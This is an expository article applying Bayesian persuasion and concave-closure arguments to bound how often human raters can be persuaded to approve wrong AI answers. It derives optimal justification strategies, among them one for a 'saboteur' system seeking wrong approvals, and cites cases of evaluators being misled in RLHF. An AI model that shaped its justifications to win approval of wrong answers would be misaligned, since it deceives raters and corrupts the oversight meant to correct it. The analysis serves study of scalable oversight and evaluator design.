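# Concavification bounds on how often raters can be persuaded to approve wrong AI answers

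## Rating an AI answer as a persuasion game

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economic theory in which a sender influences a receiver's decision by choosing what information the receiver sees. The receiver reasons correctly and knows what the sender wants, and the model gives the exact maximum for how often the sender can still get the decision it prefers. When the sender is an AI system that gives an answer with a justification, and the receiver is a person who approves or rejects that answer, this maximum is a limit on how often answers are approved, from which a limit on how often wrong answers are approved can be derived.

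### How human approval trains a model

Developers train language models on human judgments, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers begin with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests and good replies. Next they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Annotators pick one of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the picked answer the higher score. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They use the reward model instead of annotators in this last stage because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, asking people about every answer would cost too much.

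This procedure compares an answer with the truth only through the people who judged it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish the features that AI behaviour has from the features an evaluator believes it has, and feedback depends on what the evaluator believes. For instance, an evaluator may read every line of an attempted proof and still lack the competence to tell whether it is correct.

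Lang and Forré collect cases in which human evaluation went wrong. In a 2017 simulation by Amodei and colleagues, an AI system was supposed to grasp a ball with a robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models could lead people with little time or expertise to overrate the models' work on questions and programming tasks.

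The evaluators in these cases made mistakes. But persuasion theory shows that even a rater who makes no mistakes in weighing the evidence, and who knows that training has shaped the system to win approval, can approve many wrong answers.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The defendant is either guilty or innocent, and economists call an unknown fact like this the state of the world. The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor scores 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and this shared starting belief is called the prior.

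The law requires the prosecutor to report whatever he finds, so he cannot lie, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose. In the theory, an investigation is a signal, a rule that gives the probability of each possible report when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent. For example, a laboratory test that flags every guilty person and one in ten innocent people is a signal.

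If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge still puts the chance of guilt at 30% and acquits everyone. If he investigates until no doubt remains, she convicts only the guilty, who make up 30% of cases. He does best with a signal between these extremes that has two possible reports, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label *g* and *i*.

| Report | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent |
|---|---|---|
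| *g* | 1 | 3/7 |
| *i* | 0 | 4/7 |

This is easiest to check with 100 defendants. All 30 guilty defendants draw report *g*. Of the 70 innocent ones, 30 (a fraction of 3/7) also draw *g*, and the other 40 draw *i*. The judge therefore sees *g* 60 times, and 30 of those 60 defendants are guilty. When she sees *g*, she believes the defendant is guilty with probability 50%, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60 even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent. When she sees *i*, she is certain the defendant is innocent and acquits.

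The judge also knows that the prosecutor chose this investigation to get as many convictions as he could, but knowing this doesn't help her. Report *g* is still honest evidence that raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50%, and she has no better source. The prosecutor exploits the fact that she can only convict or acquit. She convicts at 50%, so making her more certain gains him nothing, and he instead chooses an investigation that also reports *g* for some innocent defendants.

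The prosecutor cannot get more convictions than this. If 31 innocent defendants drew *g*, the guilty would make up 30 of 61, or 49%, and the judge would acquit all 61. Moving a guilty defendant from *g* to *i* would lose that conviction and also make *g* weaker evidence of guilt. At exactly 50% the judge is indifferent, and the assumption in the model is that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption matters little, because with 29 innocent defendants under *g*, her belief that a defendant is guilty is 30/59, just under 51%, and the prosecutor still gets 59 convictions.

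### Beliefs that average to the prior

Bayes's rule is the arithmetic behind the judge's 50%. It turns the prior and the signal into a posterior, the belief that she holds after seeing the report. She multiplies the prior probability of guilt by the probability of the report if the defendant is guilty, and divides by the total probability of the report. For *g* this gives

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

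For *i* the top line is zero, and so is the posterior.

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that beliefs formed in this way should be well calibrated, meaning that across all the cases in which the judge holds a belief of 50%, half of the defendants are guilty. The prosecutor therefore never misleads her about the odds. Her posteriors must also average to the prior, a requirement known as Bayes plausibility. She ends at 0% in 40% of cases and at 50% in the other 60%, which averages to the prior of 30% (0.4 × 0% + 0.6 × 50%). A signal that sometimes raises her belief must lower it at other times, so no signal can leave her at 50% every time.

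Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a receiver's rationality imposes no other limit. Take any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior, and some signal will produce it. Suppose that the prosecutor wants the judge to land on 50% half the time and on 10% the other half, which averages to 30%. He needs one report that 25 of the 30 guilty and 25 of the 70 innocent defendants draw, and a second report for the remaining 5 guilty and 45 innocent. In the first group half are guilty, in the second a tenth. He can therefore stop thinking about tests and witnesses and choose directly among spreads of belief. (This one is a poor choice. It yields 50 convictions instead of 60, because five guilty defendants sit in the group that the judge acquits.)

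### The concave closure

We can find the best spread by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against μ, the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. We then draw the payoff's concave closure, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Here the closure is the straight line 2μ up to μ = 0.5, and 1 beyond that.

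Kamenica and Gentzkow's central result is that the height of the closure at the prior is the highest average payoff the sender can achieve with any signal. At a prior of 0.3, the height is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This gives the 60% conviction rate without a search through possible investigations.

A signal with two reports corresponds to a straight line between two points on the payoff graph, and the sender's average payoff is the height of that line at the prior. The spread of 10% and 50% gives a line from a payoff of 0 at belief 0.1 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.5. Moving the lower end to belief 0 raises the height at 0.3 to 0.6. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the judge would convict without hearing any evidence, so the payoff graph and its closure would coincide there and the prosecutor would have nothing to gain.

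Concavification is much older than the courtroom example. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, partly with Richard Stearns. According to Kamenica, one concern was that American negotiating strategy at a series of arms control conferences might reveal information about the American arsenal to the Russians. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeat the same game forever, where only one knows which of two possible games it is. Every move the informed player makes may reveal some of what he knows. They showed that he can spread his opponent's beliefs in any way that averages to the prior, a step now known as the splitting lemma. They also showed that the long-run payoff he can guarantee is the concave closure of what he could guarantee by never acting on his information.

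The reports circulated privately for decades before appearing in the 1995 book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In a review of the book, Sorin recalls that he found references to the reports in 1978 and got three of them only because he happened to meet a colleague who had copies. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Aumann and Maschler and call the two problems mathematically analogous.

Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, thinks that the analogy covers only the first part of Aumann and Maschler's work. Their informed player knows the state when he moves and cannot commit to a random rule, so his strategy must give him no reason to misrepresent what he knows. A Bayesian persuader chooses the experiment before learning the state, and its result is then reported reliably. The two players differ in their ability to commit, and whether an AI system can commit to a signal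 is a separate question from how the bound works.

### From the courtroom to the rater

The same game describes a person rating AI answers. Suppose 30% of a system's answers are correct, and the rater approves an answer when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be correct.

| Courtroom | Rating an AI answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor (sender) | AI system that supplies an answer with a justification | |
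| Judge (receiver) | Rater who approves or rejects | |
| Guilty or innocent | Correct or wrong | |
| Share of guilty defendants (prior) | Prior correctness rate, *p* | 30% |
| Belief at which the judge convicts | Approval threshold, *t* | 50% |
| Investigation (signal) | How often each kind of justification accompanies correct answers and wrong ones | |
| Conviction rate | Approval rate, *A* | at most 60% |

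Guilt corresponds to correctness because the judge wants to convict a guilty defendant, just as a rater wants to approve a correct answer.

The signal is the easiest entry to misread. It is the sender's whole rule for producing justifications, and a single justification is only one draw from it. If the system's justifications are either clean derivations or derivations with a visible gap, the signal specifies how often each kind appears with correct answers and with wrong ones. In Kamenica's timeline, the signal is fixed first, and the rater learns what it is. Chance then determines whether the answer is correct. The rater reads a justification drawn from the signal, updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and approves or rejects the answer.

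The optimal rule pairs the clean derivation with every correct answer and 3/7 of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the rater sees 60 with clean derivations, 30 correct and 30 wrong, and approves them all. She rejects the other 40, which have a visible gap and are all wrong.

The rater knows that the sender chose the signal to win her approval. She also knows that half of the clean derivations support wrong answers, but she still approves because her threshold is a 50% chance that the answer is correct. "Payoff" means only that an approved answer earns reward in training and a rejected one does not, so the system need not want anything. The yes-or-no verdict is a simplification, since annotators in RLHF commonly compare two answers, but it isolates the question of whether a justification is enough to win approval.

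Researchers have begun to put AI systems explicitly in the sender's role. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to build a benchmark of how well language models change people's opinions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, come closer to the rating problem. Their human receiver tries to guess a string of bits (each 0 or 1), and their AI sender, which sees the string, wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. With a single bit, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, their game is the rating game with a threshold of 50%. When the probability *p* of a 1 is below 50%, the sender in their optimal rule recommends 1 whenever the bit is 1, and with probability *p*/(1 − *p*) when the bit is 0. For *p* = 0.3, that probability is 3/7, the same as the prosecutor's.

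Yachbes and Tardos find that when the bits are independent, the human guesses no better with the sender's optimal signal than from the prior alone. In the example of 100 answers, a rater who rejected everything unread would be right about 70. A rater who studies each justification rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, so she is also right about 70, but the system's approvals rise from none to 60. She can do better when the bits are correlated. In a six-bit example that Yachbes and Tardos construct, the human's expected score rises by just over a quarter, and they prove that it can never rise by more than half under a sender-optimal signal.

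## Computing the basic bound

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate came from one prior and one threshold, but the same construction works for any prior correctness rate *p* and approval threshold *t*. It gives formulas for the highest possible approval rate and, from that, for wrong approvals, which matter most to anyone who relies on the rater.

### From the payoff graph to the formulas

The rater approves an answer if μ, her belief that it is correct, is at least *t*, and otherwise rejects it. The system's payoff is therefore 0 when μ is below *t* and 1 from *t* upward. The concave closure must be at least 0 at μ = 0 and at least 1 at μ = *t*. Because it is concave, it can't fall below the straight line μ/*t* between those two points. It needn't be higher there either, because the line is never below the payoff. From *t* upward, the closure is 1.

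By Kamenica and Gentzkow's central result, the highest approval rate is the height of the closure at the prior:

*A* = min(1, *p*/*t*).

When *p* is below *t*, the line that gives this height joins belief 0 to belief *t*. The rater therefore approves only when her belief is exactly *t*, and a share 1 − *t* of the answers she approves are wrong. Wrong approvals then make up (1 − *t*) × *p*/*t* of all answers. When *p* is *t* or more, she approves everything, and the wrong approvals are simply all the wrong answers, a share of 1 − *p*. A single expression covers both cases, since *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* is the smaller of the two quantities exactly when *p* is below *t*:

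*W* = min(*p*(1 − *t*)/*t*, 1 − *p*).

Dividing *W* by the share of wrong answers gives the false-approval rate *b*, the chance that a wrong answer gets approved. For *p* below *t* it has a neat form in terms of odds, where the odds of a probability are that probability divided by one minus itself:

*b* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [*t*/(1 − *t*)] = odds(*p*)/odds(*t*).

When *p* is at or above *t*, *b* is 100%. In the running example, the odds of *p* are 3/7 and the odds of *t* are 1, so *b* is 3/7.

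| Quantity | Formula when *p* is below *t* | *p* = 30%, *t* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, *A* | *p*/*t* | 60% |
| Wrong-approval share, *W* | *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* | 30% |
| False-approval rate, *b* | odds(*p*)/odds(*t*) | 43% |

*W* and *b* describe the same approvals, but *W* is the rate to use for estimating how many bad answers will get through in a batch of 100, while *b* is how often the rater will miss an error when there is one.

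### The signal that reaches the ceiling

Kamenica gives a recipe for recovering a signal from the beliefs that it should produce. To find how often a justification should accompany correct answers, multiply the belief that it should produce by how often it should appear overall, and divide by the prior. The persuasive justification should produce a belief of *t* and appear with a share *p*/*t* of all answers, so for correct answers the recipe gives

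*t* × (*p*/*t*) / *p* = 1.

For wrong answers, replace each probability of being correct with the probability of being wrong:

(1 − *t*) × (*p*/*t*) / (1 − *p*) = *b*.

So the system attaches the persuasive justification to every correct answer and to a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, and attaches an unpersuasive justification to the rest.

Each correct answer in the approved group allows up to (1 − *t*)/*t* wrong ones to be approved with it, or one wrong answer at a threshold of 50%. The optimal signal therefore puts every correct answer in the approved group, as in the courtroom example. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that whenever an optimal signal leads the receiver to take the sender's least preferred action, the receiver is certain that this action is right.

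A real system writes a different justification for every answer, but this variety can't push approvals above the bound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that any signal can be replaced by one with the same payoff that only recommends an action, and the receiver always follows the recommendation. The rater has two verdicts, so two kinds of justification are enough.

The rule requires a system that can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle a less well-informed sender by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test the sender could run. Suppose the best a system can do is sort 100 answers into 40 that are each 60% likely to be correct and 60 that are each 10% likely. On average, 24 of the first group and 6 of the second are correct, so *p* is still 30%. The system can give the persuasive justification to the 40 stronger answers and 10 of the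 weaker ones. On average, 25 of those 50 are correct, which is just enough for the rater to approve them. This system gets 50 approvals, 25 of them wrong, while a fully informed system would get 60 approvals, 30 of them wrong. The formulas still give valid upper bounds for the less informed system, but those bounds are higher than it can reach.

### A proof by counting

The ceiling can also be derived without a graph. If the rater approves an answer only when it is at least *t* likely to be correct, and her beliefs match the facts, then at least a fraction *t* of the approved answers are correct. The share of all answers that are both correct and approved is therefore at least *tA*. That share can't exceed *p*, because only *p* of all answers are correct. Hence *tA* ≤ *p*, and *A* ≤ *p*/*t*.

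Wrong approvals are the approved answers that are not correct, so *W* = *A* − *C*. Since *A* is at most *C*/*t*,

*W* ≤ *C*/*t* − *C* = *C*(1 − *t*)/*t* ≤ *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*.

*W* also can't exceed 1 − *p*, the share of answers that are wrong. In the running example, as in the courtroom count, 30 correct answers can support an approved group of at most 60.

Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, use the same count in a more general setting. They study senders who have only a fixed number of messages, such as a loan officer who must sum up a borrower in one of the bank's standard grades. Their receiver leaves a safe default only when some state is at least *T* likely. Every message that moves her must therefore raise the probability of the state that justifies the move to at least *T*, and that state's probability, averaged over all messages, must equal its prior.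 Aybas and Turkel call this constraint a probability budget. When the sender values only one action, the receiver takes it with probability at most the prior probability of its state divided by *T*, which for approval is *p*/*t*.

Unlike the graph, the count shows how little the bound assumes. The assumption is that the rater is calibrated, but the count requires only that at least a fraction *t* of everything she approves is correct. An overcautious rater easily meets this condition.

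The counting argument does not assume commitment, which is the sender's inability to depart from its announced signal. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly state in their web appendix that the sender gains at least as much in their game as in any other communication game. A sender without commitment may do much worse. If the system in the running example could switch to the clean derivation whenever its answer was wrong, all 100 answers would carry one. A rater who understood this would learn nothing from the derivation, remain 30% confident in each answer, and reject them all. The 60% ceiling would still hold, but the system would get no approvals.

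The bound can fail when raters are not calibrated, as a case cited by Aybas and Turkel shows. Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, bundles of loans sold in slices, which one rating agency had graded between 1997 and 2007. On average, the agency rated 75.5% of each deal AAA, though its own model justified only 63.4%. Of the AAA slices in deals issued before April 2007, only 1.3% met the agency's published default standard for that grade. Aybas and Turkel read this as consistent with a sender who widens the top grade until buyers are indifferent between buying and not buying. But buyers in the persuasion model know how the sender assigns grades. An investor who believed that AAA slices met the published standard was mistaken, so *p*/*t* did not limit how often that investor could be persuaded to buy. Nor does it limit how often a rater can be persuaded to approve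 wrong answers if the rater trusts clean derivations because they used to be reliable.

The count also gives a limit that doesn't depend on *p*. At most a fraction 1 − *t* of approved answers are wrong, so *W* never exceeds 1 − *t*, even if the rater approves every answer. With a threshold of 50%, a calibrated rater approves wrong answers in at most half of all cases, however accurate the system is. This limit is useful when *p* is unknown, as is common for questions that are hard to check, but it is loose. In the running example it is 50%, while the full formula gives 30%.

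### A system that aims for wrong approvals

So far we have assumed that the system gains from every approval. Suppose instead that it gains only when the rater approves a wrong answer, as a saboteur would. Such a system might seem able to get more errors past her than one that seeks approval for any answer.

We can check the formula for *W* by changing the payoff graph. At belief μ the answer is wrong with probability 1 − μ, so the saboteur's expected payoff is 0 below *t* and 1 − μ from *t* upward. The graph jumps to a height of 1 − *t* at belief *t*, then slopes down to 0 at belief 1. Its concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to that peak, then follows the graph down. The closure's height at the prior *p* is therefore (1 − *t*) × *p*/*t* when *p* is below *t* and 1 − *p* when *p* is above *t*, which matches the two parts of the formula.

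A saboteur gets no more wrong answers approved than an approval-seeker does, and its best signals are the same. If the rater's prior belief is below the threshold *t*, both systems must move her belief to either 0 or *t*. If it is above *t*, both need only make sure that she never rejects. The threshold limits how many wrong answers she can approve for each correct one, so a saboteur needs its correct answers approved as much as an approval-seeker does.

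*W* therefore holds whatever the system's training has rewarded, provided that the rater is calibrated. But the match between the approval-seeker's and the saboteur's best strategies depends on all raters having the same approval threshold. If half of the raters approved at 50% and half at 90%, and *p* were 30%, an approval-seeker would do best by aiming for a belief of 90%, at which all raters approve. A saboteur would aim for 50%, because few answers are wrong at 90%.

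### What happens as the system becomes more accurate

Below the threshold, the ceiling on approved wrong answers rises as the system becomes more accurate, although common sense suggests it should fall. The table holds *t* at 50% and varies *p*.

| Correct answers, *p* | Approved, *A* | Wrong and approved, *W* | Wrong answers approved, *b* | Correct approvals minus wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
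| 10% | 20% | 10% | 11% | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 43% | 0 |
| 45% | 90% | 45% | 82% | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 20 points |
| 80% | 100% | 20% | 100% | 60 points |

As *p* rises from 30% to 45%, the system makes fewer errors, 55 in every 100 answers instead of 70, but the maximum number of wrong answers it can get the rater to approve rises from 30 to 45. The number of correct answers sets this limit, because each one allows the system to get one wrong answer approved. *W* keeps rising until *p* reaches *t*. From then on, there are enough correct answers to get all the wrong ones approved, and *W* falls because fewer wrong answers remain. At *p* = 60%, *W* is 40%.

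The false-approval rate climbs to 100% at the threshold and stays there above it. A rater who starts out at least 50% confident that an answer is right will approve it unread, so the system only needs to avoid giving her a reason not to. A wrong answer from a system that is right 80% of the time can therefore be more likely to be approved than one from a system that is right 30% of the time, even though the more accurate system gives far fewer wrong answers.

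A rise in *W* doesn't leave the rater worse off, because correct approvals rise with it. At a threshold of 50%, she treats a wrong approval as exactly as bad as a correct one is good, and the last column of the table shows that the two cancel for every *p* up to 50%. They also cancel at any other threshold *t* when *p* is below *t*. In Aybas and Turkel's version of the receiver's payoffs, a correct approval is worth 1/*t* − 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and a rejection is worth 0. With a system at the ceiling, she gains *p*(1/*t* − 1) from correct approvals and loses *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* from wrong ones, and these amounts are equal. As the system improves, she does no better than if she rejected everything until *p* passes *t*.

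All these figures are maximums. A system with *p* = 45% that openly marked its wrong answers would get 45% of its answers approved, none of them wrong. Greater accuracy widens the range of possible outcomes, but whether wrong approvals rise in practice depends on how the system uses that accuracy.

### Answers that contain several claims

An AI answer usually makes more than one claim, and a rater may accept some and doubt others. The bit-string game of Yachbes and Tardos fits this case, with each bit standing for one claim. The rater scores a point for each claim she judges correctly, and the system scores a point for each claim she approves.

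Yachbes and Tardos first apply the single-claim bound to each claim separately. If claim *i* is true with probability *p*ᵢ, the rater approves it at most min(1, 2*p*ᵢ) of the time, by the same count as before. Adding these up gives a ceiling on the number of approved claims, which they call *M*. An answer with ten claims, each true 30% of the time, has a ceiling of six approvals, three of them for false claims. (They treat only a threshold of 50%, but the count works equally well with *p*ᵢ/*t* in place of 2*p*ᵢ.)

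When the claims are independent, the system can reach *M* by applying the optimal rule to each claim separately, because learning about one claim doesn't change the rater's beliefs about the others.

Correlated claims can interfere with each other, because the rater reads the whole answer and any evidence about one claim shifts her belief in the rest. The following example illustrates this using Yachbes and Tardos's scoring, though the example is not theirs. Suppose there are 100 answers, each with a main claim and three supporting claims. In 25 answers, all four claims are true. In the other 75, the main claim is false and exactly one supporting claim is true, and each supporting claim is the true one in 25 of these. The main claim is true 25% of the time, and each supporting claim is true 50% of the time. Bounding each claim separately gives a ceiling of 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5 approvals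 per answer.

The system can get an average of only 3 claims approved per answer. If it reveals nothing, the rater approves the three supporting claims and rejects the main one. To get the main claim approved in half of the answers, the system has to group the 25 fully true answers with 25 others. In the remaining 50 answers, only one supporting claim is true. The probabilities the rater assigns to the three supporting claims therefore add up to 100%, so at most two can reach the 50% needed for approval. She approves four claims in half of the answers and two in the other half, so the average is still 3.

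No other signal does better. Let *m* be the rater's belief that all four claims are true. She approves the main claim only if *m* is at least 50%, and all three supporting claims only if *m* is at least 25%. So she approves at most 2 + 4*m* claims. Her beliefs must average to the prior, so *m* averages 25% and she approves at most 3 claims on average.

The half-approval that the system loses can go to the rater. Yachbes and Tardos show why by adding the two scores for each claim. A false claim gives one point, to the system if the rater approves it and to the rater if she rejects it. A true claim gives both of them a point if she approves it and neither a point if she rejects it. The combined score is therefore at most one point per false claim and two per true claim. So if the system's best score falls short of *M* by some amount, an optimal signal can raise the rater's score above what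 she gets from the prior alone by at most that amount.

In the four-claim example, a rater who relies only on the prior scores 2.25 out of 4. Under the grouping signal she can score 2.75, if the system also sorts the remaining 50 answers so that each kind of justification rules out one supporting claim. Under silence she still scores 2.25. The system gets 3 approvals either way, so its payoff gives it no reason to choose the signal that helps her. Yachbes and Tardos's results about the rater all describe her best outcome among the signals that are optimal for the system, but don't guarantee that she will get that outcome.

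To limit that best case, Yachbes and Tardos need a signal that works for the system under any pattern of correlation. In theirs, the system draws a decoy from the same prior as the truth and shows the rater both bit strings without saying which is which. Each is equally likely to be the truth, so any claim that is true in either has at least a 50% chance of being true, and she approves it. She rejects a claim only if it is false in both strings, so a claim with probability *p*ᵢ is approved at a rate of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)². This is always at least halfway from *p*ᵢ, the rate under full honesty, to the claim's ceiling of min(1, 2*p*ᵢ).

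An optimal signal does at least as well as the decoy, so the system falls short of *M* by at most half of the total distance between honesty and the ceiling. For each claim, that distance is the smaller of *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ, which is also how often a rater who relies on the prior alone misjudges the claim. An optimal signal can therefore remove at most half of the errors she would make from the prior. She gets at least half of the claims right from the prior by picking the likelier verdict, so the signal can multiply her score by at most 3/2.

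How close a sender-optimal signal can come to 3/2 is an open question. The best case that Yachbes and Tardos found has six claims, five of them each true half of the time and one true 40% of the time. Only six of the 64 possible combinations of true and false occur. Bounding each claim separately gives a ceiling of 5.8 approvals on average, but the correlations between claims lower the maximum to 5. Yachbes and Tardos prove this with a dual certificate, a set of weights on the possible combinations and on the rater's approval conditions that shows no signal can average more than 5. The rater's score can rise by the full 0.8 difference, from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. She would have made 2.9 errors from the prior alone, so the signal removes a little over a quarter of them, while the general limit allows half.

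Weak correlations between claims make little difference. If every combination of claims is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, Yachbes and Tardos's results guarantee that the system gets at least 95% of the claim-by-claim ceiling and that the rater improves by at most 10%. Adding up the single-claim bounds therefore gives almost the exact maximum when an answer's claims are nearly independent. When the claims are correlated in complicated ways, the sum is still a valid ceiling on approvals, but the system may be unable to reach it.

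## Setting the approval threshold

The prior correctness rate *p* depends on the AI system, but the people who collect the ratings can influence the approval threshold *t*. They can choose raters who care more about errors, or write a guideline that tells raters how sure to be before approving an answer. Either change lowers the upper bound on wrong approvals, but only a guideline stricter than the rater's own judgment leaves her better off.

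### Deriving the threshold from the cost of errors

A rater can make two kinds of mistake: approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. Suppose that a wrong approval costs *k* times as much as a wrong rejection. If she believes an answer is correct with probability μ, approving it costs her (1 − μ) × *k* on average and rejecting it costs her μ × 1. She approves when the first cost is no larger than the second, which happens from

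*t* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

upward. In words, the threshold is the cost of approving a wrong answer divided by the sum of both costs. Equal costs give 50%. A programmer who thinks that merging a faulty patch is nine times as bad as sending back a good one should approve at 90%.

The odds of *t* are *k*, so the false-approval rate derived earlier becomes *b* = odds(*p*)/*k*. Doubling the relative harm of a wrong approval halves the largest share of wrong answers that the system can get approved, as long as *p* is below the threshold. The table applies this to the running example, in which 30% of answers are correct.

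| Cost ratio, *k* | Threshold, *t* | Approved, *A* | Wrong and approved, *W* | Wrong answers approved, *b* | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 43% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 40% | 10% | 14% | 90% |
| 9 | 90% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 96.7% |

In every row the rater approves all 30 correct answers, because the optimal signal always puts them in the approved group. A higher threshold only reduces how many wrong answers can join them, and each extra percentage point removes fewer than the last. Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% removes ten wrong approvals per 100 answers, raising it from 60% to 75% removes another ten, and raising it from 75% to 90% removes fewer than seven.

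A threshold has no effect on the ceiling until it exceeds *p*, though. If 80% of a system's answers are correct, raters with thresholds of 50% and 75% can both approve everything, including the 20% that are wrong. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers the ceiling on *W* to 8.9%. So a threshold that lowers the ceiling for one system may have no effect for a more accurate one.

Courts offer a case in which the two errors plainly differ in cost. Robertson (2018), in *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, changes the prosecutor example so that the judge suffers a loss of λ when she convicts an innocent defendant. She still gains Π from a just verdict and gets 0 from acquitting a guilty one. Convicting an innocent defendant therefore costs her Π + λ, the gain she gives up plus the loss she suffers, and acquitting a guilty one costs her only Π. Putting these costs into the formula gives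 Robertson's threshold,

*t* = (Π + λ)/(2Π + λ).

Robertson sets Π to 1 and λ to 2.75, the average of published experimental estimates of loss aversion. The threshold is then 15/19, or about 79%. The prosecutor's best conviction rate falls from 60% to 38%, and the share of innocent defendants whom the judge convicts falls from 43% to 11%. The conviction rate isn't very sensitive to the estimate of λ, since a λ of 2 would give 40%.

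Robertson also shows that no finite amount of loss aversion completely removes the prosecutor's advantage. As λ grows, the conviction rate approaches 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty, but always stays above it. Similarly, the ceiling on *W* is above zero however much a rater dislikes approving wrong answers, unless she insists on certainty.

### Strict raters and strict rules

Strict raters make fewer errors, as the last column of the table shows. But a rater who is strict because she gives wrong approvals more weight does no better by her own measure than if she rejected everything, as the earlier payoff comparison showed for any threshold above *p*. At *k* = 9, her 3.33 wrong approvals give a total loss of 30, the same as wrongly rejecting all 30 correct answers. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in an example about product trials, where the seller's best trial leaves buyers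 just willing to buy and the seller takes the whole benefit of the information.

The rater gains if the standard is higher than her own indifference point. Suppose both errors are equally bad for her, so she would approve at 50% confidence if left to herself, but she has to follow a guideline to approve only at 90%. To get approvals, a system must now supply justifications that leave her 90% sure. Out of every 100 answers, of which 30 are correct, she approves the 30 correct ones and 3.3 wrong ones, so about 97% of her verdicts are right. Under her own threshold of 50%, only 70% would be right, which she could achieve by rejecting everything.

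This works only if she follows the guideline even when she would rather approve. Suppose the system's justification leaves her 60% sure that an answer is correct. By her own weighting of errors, rejecting it is a mistake, because it is more likely to be right than wrong. But if she approves it, the system has no incentive to offer better evidence next time, and her confidence in the answers she approves falls back to 50%.

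Kamenica and Gentzkow consider the extreme case in a footnote. If the receiver can commit to the sender's least preferred action whenever she has any doubt, the sender's best reply is to reveal everything. For a rater, this means approving an answer only when she is 100% sure it is correct. If the system knows which answers are correct, she would then approve exactly those answers.

A receiver can make such a promise believable by dealing with the same sender many times. In the repeated games of *Information Bargaining* (2025), the receiver can announce what payoff would satisfy her and ignore the sender until she gets it. Ignoring the sender lowers her payoff in the short run, but it can be rational if it forces the sender to reveal more later.

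Drug regulation has a longer record with fixed standards, and Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model it directly. A drug company pays for research, whose results move everyone's belief about the drug up or down as they come in, and an evaluator decides whether to approve. They compare three arrangements, which they match to stages in American history:

- In the early days of drug regulation, companies tested as much as they liked and doctors could only take or leave the result. In the model, the company stops testing as soon as belief reaches the evaluator's indifference point.
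- A 1938 law, passed after some 106 people died from a medicine containing a toxic solvent, made companies submit safety data and led to a regulator that could ask for more. Neither side is committed to anything in this version.
- After amendments in 1962, which followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide, the Food and Drug Administration could set its standard before research began.

When research is free and nobody minds waiting, the company-controlled version gives Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, in which every good drug passes but so do too many bad ones. An evaluator who commits to a standard beforehand gets full information and makes no errors, as in the footnote.

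The advice changes when research is costly, because the company then abandons some drugs too early from the evaluator's point of view. It bears the whole cost of testing, while she shares the benefit. An evaluator who can't commit to a standard makes this worse. She pays nothing for further tests, so she always holds out for a belief above her indifference point, and the company expects this and gives up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani show that an evaluator who can commit should therefore announce a more lenient standard than she would end up demanding case by case, which benefits both sides. They also mention a refinement by McClellan (2017), in which the evaluator starts with a high standard and lowers it towards her indifference point if early results are discouraging, so that research continues.

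So a strict guideline has no downside in the model if an AI system can gather evidence without time or effort. But a system may have to run tests or search for sources, and if its training penalizes the time this takes, a very strict guideline could lead it to stop gathering evidence. The rater would then lose some correct answers too.

Raters can also look for their own evidence, which raises a different commitment problem. *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger, 2020) studies certifiers who rely partly on what applicants disclose and partly on their own tests. Applicants may disclose less if the certifier can't commit to how much she will test. A guideline that fixes only the approval threshold doesn't commit raters to an amount of testing.

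### When the system is itself unsure

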